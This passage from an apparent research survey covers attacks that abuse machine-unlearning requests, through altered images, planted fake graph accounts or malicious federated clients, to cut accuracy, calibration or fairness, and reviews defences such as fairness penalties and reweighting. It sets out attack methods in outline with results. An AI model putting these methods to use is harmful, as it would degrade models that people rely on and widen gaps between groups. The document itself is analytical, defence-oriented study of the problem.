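Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, ask what happens if a model owner unlearns data that was never in the training set. Their attacker slightly alters real training images and submits the altered versions for deletion. The attacker chooses the alterations by gradient ascent on the loss that the model will have on the remaining data after unlearning. The owner also unlearns by gradient ascent, using one of three versions of the method.

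On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, an attack using only ten images lowered accuracy on the remaining data by an average of 91 points. The lowest test accuracy in the white-box experiments was 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. These are worst cases because the researchers searched for the most damaging attack settings.

In the black-box version, where the attacker sees only the model's loss, the attack lowered test accuracy to 8.5% and 1.3%. But the method needs the loss after each trial set is unlearned, so the attacker would have to either get the owner to process many trial requests or run the unlearning on a copy of the model.

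In one of two further experiments that are closer to an attack on fairness, Huang and colleagues aimed the damage at a single class of CIFAR-10 images. They greatly lowered accuracy on that class while keeping the drop on the other classes below 10 points. A class of images is not a demographic group, and overall accuracy could still fall noticeably, but the result shows that an unlearning request can concentrate harm on one part of the data.

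Another test assumed that the owner replaces each submitted image with the closest one in the training set, so that the model unlearns only real records. Out of 3,000 random choices of ten training images, the most harmful raised the error on the remaining data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal choice. An attacker can therefore do harm just by choosing which valid records to delete, as in the student experiments. The choice mattered most for small batches under gradient ascent, but more for large batches under exact unlearning.

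### Planting accounts in order to delete them

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Attack by Unlearning*, study attacks on graph neural networks. These models learn from connected items, such as accounts in a social network, and classify each item using its neighbours. The attacker creates fake accounts, chooses their features, labels and connections, and waits for the owner to train a model. The attacker then asks the owner to delete the fake accounts. Zhang and colleagues call this an unlearning corruption attack.

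The attacker doesn't see the model but knows the whole original graph. The attacker designs the accounts by training a surrogate model, simulating unlearning with a single gradient step, and maximising the surrogate's loss after that step. A second term in the objective keeps the model accurate when genuine users ask for deletion, so that their requests don't trigger the damage.

The fake accounts equalled 5% of the original graph, and each had five connections. The table shows accuracy under GIF, an unlearning method based on influence functions.

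| Dataset | Before the deletions | After the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6% | 61.0% |
| Citeseer | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| Pubmed | 83.5% | 24.4% |
| Flickr | 43.2% | 28.6% |

Before the deletions, the Citeseer model was as accurate as one trained without fake accounts, so a test at launch would have found nothing wrong. The damage varied a lot, with a standard deviation of nearly 14 points over five runs on Pubmed.

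Some of this damage comes from fragile unlearning methods rather than from how the attacker designed the planted accounts. With the unlearning method CEU, deleting randomly designed accounts lowered accuracy on Pubmed by 41 points, compared with 60 for optimised ones. With gradient ascent on Cora, the drops were 31 and 35 points.

The fake-account attack depends on approximate unlearning. If the owner retrains from scratch without the fake accounts, the model is the same as if the attacker had never signed up. An attack that deletes genuine records can work even when the owner retrains from scratch.

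### Harm that accuracy does not show

Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation, called a client, trains on its own records and sends the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of banks that share a credit-rating model. One bank wants the model to give a low rating to another bank's creditworthy customer.

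The malicious bank uses influence functions to find which of its own records most help the model classify the target correctly. It keeps those with the target's label, moves their features towards the target's, and asks the server to unlearn the altered information. This pushes the decision boundary past the target. The bank needs to know the target's features, but not the other banks' training data.

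The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average over three datasets, with two malicious clients out of 10 or 20 and requests covering 0.3% of the data. Average accuracy fell by less than one point on each dataset. When the clients had different mixes of data, success ranged from 49% to 84% across datasets. On real credit records, the success rate was 55%, for a model that was only about 56% accurate before the attack. A federated version of the earlier attack by Zhao and colleagues, which chooses real records to delete, did much worse, succeeding at best about 20% of the time under one of the two unlearning methods.

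Accuracy held, which isn't surprising because one wrong prediction in a test set of 10,000 changes it by 0.01 percentage points. An attack on fairness has to change predictions about many people at once, but Chen and colleagues report that the success rate fell by about 45% on average as the number of simultaneous targets rose from one to nine.

Some of the researchers behind the student experiments have since attacked a model's confidence in its predictions. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, choose genuine training records to delete so that the model becomes too sure or not sure enough about chosen cases, while its predicted labels stay the same. Their search is also faster. Where the student attack simulates unlearning 120 times, this one uses the approximation

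$$\ell(\theta^u) - \ell(\theta^*) \approx -\tau\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*)^{\top}\, \Psi,$$

in which $\ell$ is the loss that the attacker wants to lower and $\tau\Psi$ is the change that unlearning subtracts from the parameters. The attacker picks the records whose deletion makes $\Psi$ point as nearly as possible in the direction of $\nabla_\theta \ell$.

The attack increased expected calibration error, the average difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, this error rose from 0.10 to 0.34, while random deletion left it at 0.10. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the attack raised it from 0.20 to 0.43.

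Qian and colleagues' attack is the most similar to the fairness attack, because the attacker only deletes records and leaves the most visible measure of performance unchanged. Qian and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. But if a university sent every uncertain prediction to staff for review, an attacker who lowered the model's confidence about men could make men wait longer for a decision. AEOD would not change, because it is calculated only from the final predictions.

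### When clients leave a shared model

In *FedShard*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test an attack in which malicious clients join a federated system, train the shared model on data like the victims', then leave and ask for their data to be unlearned. If the unlearning method removes too much, the remaining clients with similar data get a worse model. Their unlearning method, also called FedShard, is meant to prevent this. It trains small groups of clients separately and merges them in stages, so when a client leaves, only the groups that contained it need retraining.

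"Fairness" in this work means fairness between clients. The researchers compare how much accuracy each client loses with how unusual its data is. For client $c$, let $x_c$ be the loss of accuracy on its data and $y_c$ the distance between its data and that of the most similar client still in the system, both rescaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1. The unfairness score is the average over all clients of

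$$(x_c + y_c)\left(\frac{1}{x_c} + \frac{1}{y_c}\right).$$

This reaches its minimum of 4 when the two values are equal. A client that loses 0.9 even though a very similar client, at a distance of 0.1, remains contributes 11.1.

A model can do well on this score and still treat men and women very differently within every client. It can even score well by harming a minority. If the only client with many records from a small ethnic group leaves, the score is best when accuracy on that client's data falls sharply, because no similar data remains. That fall also widens the gap for people in the group who still depend on the model. Client fairness would come close to demographic fairness only if each client mainly served one group, as schools in a segregated city might.

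To test the attack, Wen and colleagues split CIFAR-10 by label and gave one part to 48 clients and the other to 16. The 16 clients acted as the attackers, then all left.

| Unlearning method | Clients harmed | Unfairness score |
|---|---|---|
| FedEraser (approximate) | 20.83% | 9.81 |
| RapidRetrain (approximate) | 22.91% | 9.14 |
| FedRecovery (approximate) | 28.50% | 21.55 |
| Full retraining | 0% | 6.23 |
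| FATS (exact) | 0% | 6.42 |
| FedShard (exact) | 0% | 5.95 |

The first two percentages correspond to 10 and 11 of the 48 remaining clients. The third doesn't correspond to a whole number of clients out of either 48 or 64. The paper also doesn't specify how much accuracy a client had to lose to count as harmed.

The test also differs from the attack it is meant to represent, in which the victims are clients with data similar to the attackers'. In the test, every client with the attackers' labels left, and the 48 who remained had images of different things. The result is therefore evidence that approximate unlearning can harm the remaining clients, but not that an attacker can aim the harm at clients with similar data.

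A separate experiment comes closer to that, because only five of the 16 clients left and 11 with similar data stayed. Wen and colleagues calculated whether each remaining client would be better off leaving too, given its loss of accuracy and the cost of unlearning. The approximate methods FedEraser and RapidRetrain led more clients to leave, while full retraining, FATS and FedShard did not. This supports the idea that unlearning can drive away people similar to those who left, although the clients were simulated and followed a fixed rule.

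Retraining counts as safe in both experiments because it removes no more than the departing clients contributed. That doesn't stop it from widening a demographic gap. When De Min and colleagues deleted half of the blond men from a set of photographs, full retraining widened the gap between men and women.

### How close are these attacks to real systems?

The table compares the attacks by what the attacker controls and what an owner would still see working.

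| Attack | Attacker controls | Harmed | Kept intact | Largest or standard size tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student data, 2024 | Deletions or changes to records | Equality between groups | Accuracy, for some models | About 20% of training records |
| Chan and Tong | Added records | Equality between men and women | Little | As many records as the original data |
| Huang and colleagues | Altered images to unlearn | Accuracy, overall or on one class | Most accuracy on other classes, if aimed at one | 10 to 100 images |
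| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Fake accounts, later deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy before deletion | 5% of the graph |
| Chen and colleagues | Changes to the attacker's own records | Predictions about chosen people | Overall accuracy | 10% of requests |
| Qian and colleagues, 2025 | Deletions | Confidence | Predicted labels | Records similar to each target |
| Wen and colleagues | Clients that join and leave | Accuracy for other clients | Not reported | 16 of 64 clients |

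None of these papers describes an attack on a working system, and the experiments use research datasets. A lack of known incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because a system's owners could easily miss an attack.

There is also little evidence about deployment. In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because machine unlearning "has not yet been widely deployed". It is unclear how much this has changed in the two years since. Zhang and colleagues call their graph attack highly practical, arguing that an attacker could easily create accounts and collect public data, but they do not name an organisation that runs approximate unlearning on a live model.

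An attack on fairness doesn't need a special unlearning system. Many organisations could delete a person's record from the database and leave it out the next time they retrain, which amounts to exact unlearning with a delay. A well-chosen set of deletions could still widen the gap between groups. *Unlearn and Burn* and the graph attack were designed for model owners who use approximate updates.

Controlling enough data is the harder requirement. The largest attack on student data probably changed about 3,000 records, and even 5% of that training set would be 750 people. Ten images were enough in *Unlearn and Burn* partly because each request changed the model so much. If the loss was averaged over the batch, as is usual, each of the ten gradients had a weight of 0.002, which is 100 times the 0.00002 used in most of the student experiments. The comparison is rough because the models are very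 different, but it suggests that an attacker who controls few records needs the model's owner to use an unlearning method that takes large steps.

Faking 750 university students would be difficult. A learning platform with free sign-up is more exposed, because an attacker could open many accounts and deliberately pass or fail courses. Federated systems may be the most exposed, since one bank out of ten could hold a tenth of the training data without any fake accounts. Even in federated systems, though, Chen and colleagues found that attack success dropped sharply when malicious clients made up only about 3% of the participants.

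## Which defences could prevent or repair the damage?

Researchers have tested several defences against deletions that fall mostly on one group, but apparently none against a batch of requests optimised to widen the gap between groups. Of the two best-supported defences, one adds a fairness penalty to the model's training and the other gives extra weight to the remaining members of a group that has lost records. Both carry out the deletion, but they require the model's owner to know who belongs to which group.

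### Training with a fairness penalty

The defence in *Fair Machine Unlearning* begins before any request arrives. The owner trains a logistic regression by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}(\theta).$$

The first two terms are the ordinary prediction loss and a penalty on large parameters. The last term is the signed group loss, which squares the average difference in scores between people from the two groups who had the same outcome. The owner's training keeps this loss small, with $\gamma$ setting its weight, while an attacker tries to increase it.

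Ordinary unlearning formulas don't work on this loss because they require each record to add one separate term, so that the owner can remove a person by taking out that person's gradient. In the group loss, each man forms a pair with every woman who had the same outcome, and deleting him also changes the number of pairs in the average. Oesterling and colleagues expand the square into a single sum over sets of four people, two from each group, and drop every set that contains the deleted person.

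With 1,000 men and 1,000 women there are a trillion such sets, but the calculation is easier than it sounds. For a logistic regression, the penalty depends on the records only through a few counts and averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = (v^{\top}\theta)^2, \qquad v = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \frac{n_{1y}\,n_{2y}}{n_1 n_2}\,\big(\bar x_{1y} - \bar x_{2y}\big)$$

Here $\bar x_{1y}$ is the average feature vector of the $n_{1y}$ people in the first group with outcome $y$, and likewise for the second group. The owner can delete someone from the penalty by updating one count and one average. The whole model then takes a single step towards the best fit on the remaining data $\mathcal{D}_r$:

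$$\theta^{u} = \theta^{*} - H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{*}; \mathcal{D}_r),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the full loss on $\mathcal{D}_r$. This is a second-order update with the fairness penalty built into both the gradient and the Hessian.

Oesterling and colleagues also add random noise to the training loss, which lets them state a guarantee in terms of probabilities. For any set $T$ of possible models,

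$$\Pr(\theta^{u} \in T) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr(\theta^{\text{retrained}} \in T) + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone who sees the model can hardly tell whether the owner unlearned the record or retrained without it.

Another theorem, on fairness, limits how far the unlearned model's AEOD can exceed that of a model retrained with the same penalty, and the limit approaches zero as the dataset grows. It doesn't limit the retrained model's own AEOD. If an attacker found deletions that made even the retrained model unfair, the owner would have an unfair model even though the theorem held.

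The theorem also gives only a weak guarantee for batches as large as those in the student experiments. The limit shrinks with more data only if the number of deletions from each group grows no faster than the square root of the group's size. For two groups of 7,500 students, that means roughly 90 deletions each, but the largest attack on student data probably changed about 3,000 records. The worst-case formula can be very loose even for one deletion. With $\mu = 0.0001$, the setting for the Adult census data, it allows the unlearned parameters to be more than 400 units from the retrained ones, which is too loose to be useful.

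The experiments are better evidence. Oesterling and colleagues used the COMPAS and Adult datasets and a survey of high school students, with race as the sensitive attribute in each. They deleted up to 20% of the training records at random or from the majority group, and up to 10% from the minority group.

After random deletion, the fair update had nearly the same AEOD as retraining with the penalty. It had a lower AEOD than every method without a penalty, by a wide margin on COMPAS. SISA was erratic and sometimes left a wider gap than ordinary retraining. Majority deletion gave similar results.

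In Adult, the minority is only 10% of the data, so deleting 10% of the records, all from the minority, removes almost the whole group. The penalty then had almost no minority records to compare with the majority, and AEOD varied widely between runs, even for full retraining with the penalty. On the other two datasets, the fair update closely matched fair retraining.

The fair update lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points compared with ordinary retraining, and in some tests it raised accuracy. It ran 2 to 20 times faster than retraining, but the speedup matters little for small models, since retraining on Adult took only 37 seconds. A university with a logistic regression could skip the fair update and retrain with the penalty after each batch.

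An attacker might get around the penalty, because the signed group loss can be close to zero while AEOD is not. The penalty also compares only people whose records remain. Suppose men and women who passed both have an average score of 2.0, and the attacker gets the records of the top-scoring fifth of these men deleted. Those men average 4.0, so the remaining men average 1.5. A strong penalty would push all men's scores up by about 0.5 to close a gap that exists only in the remaining data, so new male students who go on to pass would average about 2.5. The owner could instead compute the penalty on a separate set of labelled records that the attacker doesn't control, but this idea is untested.

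### Giving the remaining records more weight

De Min and colleagues keep the ordinary loss and change how often training uses each record. They define a group by both outcome and sensitive attribute, such as men who passed. If a group had $N_g$ records before the deletions and $N'_g$ afterwards, each remaining record gets the weight $N_g / N'_g$. For example, if 100 of the 500 men who passed have their records deleted, training uses each of the other 400 records 1.25 times as often. In the earlier example of 1,000 men, this raises the men's pass rate in the training data from 44% back to 50%, so the retrained model no longer lowers every man's predicted chance of passing.

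The table shows the results after removing half of one group's images from the training set. Each cell lists the values for the original model, plain retraining, and retraining with the new weights, in that order, in percent or percentage points. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which the background (land or water) is the sensitive attribute.

| Dataset | Group that lost half its images | Accuracy on that group | Equalized odds gap | Overall accuracy |
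|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 40.6 → 34.4 → 41.3 | 24.2 → 27.0 → 23.9 | 95.9 → 95.9 → 95.8 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds on land | 56.6 → 49.4 → 51.6 | 26.2 → 30.4 → 28.3 | 87.7 → 86.5 → 87.2 |
| FairFace | African-American people aged 20 to 29 | 71.2 → 58.7 → 69.6 | 5.4 → 9.2 → 5.6 | 57.2 → 56.5 → 56.7 |

Reweighting undid nearly all the damage on CelebA and FairFace but recovered only about a third of the lost group accuracy on Waterbirds. The affected Waterbirds group is so small that a tenth of it is five images, and De Min and colleagues think the network overfitted the few images that were left.

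Reweighting aims only to restore the original model's level of fairness. De Min and colleagues also tried group-DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently performs worst. It reduced the equalized odds gap to 12.5 points on CelebA, 7.3 on Waterbirds and 2.3 on FairFace, well below the original gaps, but it also lowered overall accuracy on FairFace by nearly 6 points. De Min and colleagues prefer reweighting partly because group-DRO can raise accuracy on the deleted images, which makes it harder to judge whether an approximate method has removed their influence. This objection doesn't apply to an owner who retrains from scratch, because the retrained model was not trained on those images.

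For owners who cannot retrain, De Min and colleagues propose MIU (Mutual Information-aware Machine Unlearning). It fine-tunes the existing network for ten passes with three aims:

- On the deleted images, reduce the mutual information between the network's internal features and the group labels. This measures how much the features reveal about someone's group, and a small extra network estimates it.
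- On the remaining images, keep that mutual information close to its value in the original network, so that the treatment of other groups doesn't drift.
- Continue ordinary training on the remaining images, with the new weights.

MIU came close to reweighted retraining, with equalized odds gaps of 24.0, 28.3 and 5.8 points on the three datasets. Much of the benefit on CelebA comes from the weights, since MIU without them left a gap of 26.1 points, and SCRUB with the same weights left a gap of 23.7 points.

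MIU does not formally guarantee forgetting, and one of the tests for forgetting is uninformative on FairFace. In this test, a classifier predicts whether each deleted image was in the model's training data. It classified more than 99% of the deleted images as training data, even for models retrained without them.

Reweighting corrects the size of each group but ignores which people were deleted, and this is its main weakness against an optimised attack. In the student experiments, the attack was strong because of which individuals it chose. Suppose that half of the 500 passing men rarely click on course material, and the attacker has 100 of those 250 deleted. After reweighting, the remaining 150 count as 187.5 people and the 250 frequent clickers count as 312.5. The total is back to 500, but the model still learns that men who pass are usually frequent clickers.

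De Min and colleagues mention in their broader impact discussion that someone could misuse unlearning by targeting groups, and they expect their methods to counteract the resulting bias. Their experiments support this when the unlearned images are chosen at random within a group.

### Models that learn from networks

*Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* presents FGU, a method that divides a network of connected people into shards, as SISA does with ordinary records. After a deletion, FGU retrains the affected shards with a penalty on the demographic parity gap. It then applies a similar penalty to the combined model, because shard models that are each fair can still be unfair when combined.

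The paper reports that bias grows with the share of data deleted, but the evidence is mixed. On Pokec-n, data from a Slovak social network, the parity gap was 7.8 points before any deletion and 12.3, 18.2 and 31.5 after retraining without 5%, 10% and 20% of the people and connections. On German credit data, the gap was 36.7 points before any deletion, 19.8 after 5% was removed and 40.5 after 20%. The average model was also fairer with 10% removed than before any deletion. The results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 26.7 points over ten runs at the 20% level.

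FGU kept the gap below 4 points on both datasets. Retraining the whole model with a fairness penalty kept it below 7 points, so most of FGU's improvement comes from the penalty. At 20% deletion on Pokec-n, FGU's accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary retraining.

Model owners often know the group membership of only some people in their data. *FairGU* (Luo, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to estimate the missing group labels and uses the estimates to train a fair classifier. During training, an adversarial model predicts each person's group from the classifier's internal features, and the classifier learns features that make this prediction difficult. When a deletion request arrives, FairGU finds the parameters that matter much more for the deleted people than for the training set as a whole and shrinks them towards zero.

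After 5% of the people in an income dataset were deleted, the parity gap was 0.4 points with FairGU and between 9 and 12 points with four unlearning methods that ignore fairness. But FairGU doesn't check fairness when it shrinks the parameters. An attacker could look for deletions that weaken the parameters responsible for equal treatment, and Luo and colleagues don't describe choosing deletions that way. Estimating people's race or gender also creates new sensitive information about people who may have chosen not to share it.

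GUIC, the certified method from Wang and colleagues, aims to treat similar individuals alike, so it needs no group labels. It replaces the deleted person with a stand-in so that the fairness constraints on that person's neighbours stay in place. On a dataset of bail decisions, the original model scored 74.5 for individual fairness, where higher is better. Full retraining scored 72.8, GUIC 71.7, and the other fast methods about 57. Retraining therefore lost little fairness, and most of the harm in this test came from approximate updates.

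The stand-in raises a privacy problem. GUIC builds it from the deleted person's own features by removing the one direction that most affects the model's loss and adding a little noise. Each person in the Pokec data has 59 features, so the stand-in keeps 58 of the 59 dimensions almost unchanged. The certificate covers what the released model reveals about the person, but the owner would still hold a lightly altered copy of the record, which seems hard to reconcile with a request for erasure.

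### Repairing the model afterwards

A model owner who finds a wider gap between groups can use unlearning to repair the model, by also removing records that make it unfair. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) tested this on three image datasets. In one of them, CelebA, far more women than men are smiling, so a model that detects smiles can learn to associate smiling with gender.

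Gradient ascent on the biased images reduced the demographic parity gap by 97%, but the results table shows that accuracy on test images fell from 94.2% to 50.9%. That is close to random guessing, which would treat men and women equally. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports such gains "with minimal accuracy loss". Retraining without the biased images kept accuracy at 92.3% but widened the parity gap by 30%. Aylapuram and colleagues combine forgetting, fairness, accuracy, privacy and speed into one score, which still ranks gradient ascent first on CelebA, so a model's owner should look at accuracy and the gap separately.

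Repairing a model by completely removing a fixed share of its training records treats borderline records like the most harmful ones and can push the bias in the opposite direction. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a linear model on the Adult dataset and measured the effect of removing each record individually. About half of the removals made the model slightly fairer, and the effects on fairness and on test loss were almost uncorrelated (−0.11).

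They instead let the owner remove a fraction $r_i$ of each record's influence, where 1 is full removal and a negative value makes the record count more. Let $f_i$ be the estimated change in the gap if record $i$ is removed, and $u_i$ the estimated change in loss on validation data. Up to a change of sign in the weights, they solve

$$\min_{r}\; \sum_i r_i f_i + \lambda \sum_i r_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i r_i f_i \ge -\Delta, \quad \sum_i r_i u_i \le 0.$$

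With $\Delta$ set to the current gap, the first constraint stops the repair from overshooting into the opposite bias. The second keeps the estimated loss from rising. This repair problem is close to the attacker's problem with the sign reversed. Qiao and colleagues report better fairness and a smaller loss of performance than with complete removal.

In the toy example with five records, the gap is 8 points after the attacker has A and C deleted. If the original scores still hold, the model owner can remove record E, which reduces the gap to 3 points but leaves only two records, and the person behind E never asked to be deleted. Alternatively, the model owner can count record B twice, which reduces the gap to 4 points and also lowers the loss, without removing any more records.

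Deleting the data of people who did not request deletion harms more than accuracy. The model learns less about people like them, and if they belong to a small group, it may perform worse for that group. An attacker could also exploit the repair, since every hostile deletion would prompt the owner to delete more data. If undoing an attack took as many deletions as the attack, an attack that removed 10% of the records would lead the owner to lose 20% in total.

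Changing the cut-off for one group avoids these drawbacks. In the earlier example of a group whose true and false positive rates both fell, a lower cut-off for that group would raise both again. The owner must know each person's group at the time of prediction, and the fix fails if the deletions have changed how the model ranks people within the group, because no single cut-off can then restore both rates.

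### What the tests leave out

The table compares the defences by the labels they need, whether they honour a request, and which deletions researchers used to test them.

| Defence | Group labels | Does it honour the deletion? | Deletions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair unlearning | Every training record | Yes, with a probabilistic guarantee | Random, overall or within one group |
| Reweighted retraining | Every training record | Yes, keeping only the old group sizes | Random within chosen groups |
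| MIU | Every training record | Approximately, without a guarantee | Random within chosen groups |
| FGU | Every person in the network | Yes, by retraining shards | Random, overall or within one group |
| FairGU | Some people, with estimates for the rest | Approximately, without a guarantee | 5% of people |
| GUIC | None | In the model, but it keeps an altered copy | Genuine requests, not attacks |
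| Removing or reweighting further records | Enough people to measure the gap | Only if the owner also unlearns the requested records | Records the owner chose |

FAUN, the method for models that answer questions about images, also needs no labels, but it forgot less than retraining did and was tested by removing half of a group. De Min and colleagues cite research on forget sets chosen to be especially hard to unlearn, so worst-case testing is familiar in the field. Those tests measure how well a model forgets, not whether the deletions widen a gap between groups.

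The missing experiment, running the attack on student data against the fair update, would need roughly 18 minutes of simulation. The attack simulates the owner's unlearning method 120 times, and the fair update took about 9 seconds on the Adult dataset. The attacker would need to know about the defence and optimise against it, because a batch designed for an undefended model would make the defence look stronger than it is.

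### Controls on how requests are handled

The defence with the strongest case is to compare the old and new models on the same audit set before each release, although the support for it comes from sampling arithmetic, not an experiment. If the new model fails the audit, going back to the old one would keep the deleted people's data in use. The owner therefore has to produce a fairer model without those records, by reweighting the remaining data, adding a fairness penalty or changing the decision cut-offs.

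Pooling requests into one monthly batch would not prevent the harm, because full retraining produces the same final model however the requests are grouped. Genuine requests in the batch don't cancel the hostile ones, because deletions spread evenly over everyone leave the gap unchanged on average. But pooling hides the intermediate models, which an attacker can exploit against SISA, and it combines several small increases in the gap into a larger one that an audit is more likely to catch. Pooling suits retraining better than approximate updates, whose errors can grow quickly with batch size. In the worst-case bound for fair unlearning, the error grows at least with the square of the number of deletions.

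Limiting how many requests one person can make would do little, because an attacker can act through many people who each have a right to erasure. The model's owner could instead limit how much any one record can change the model. In logistic regression, a stronger penalty on large parameters does this by raising the minimum curvature of the loss. In the bound by Zhao and colleagues, doubling that curvature halves the maximum change, all else equal. Clipping each record's gradient during training serves a similar purpose, but Oesterling and colleagues cite research in which privacy methods of this kind conflicted with group fairness. The resulting model might be harder to attack but less fair from the start.

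Requests to change a record are easier to control than requests to delete one, because the owner can reject impossible values and ask for evidence for each correction with almost no effort. Nobody has tested how much damage an attacker could do with valid values alone.
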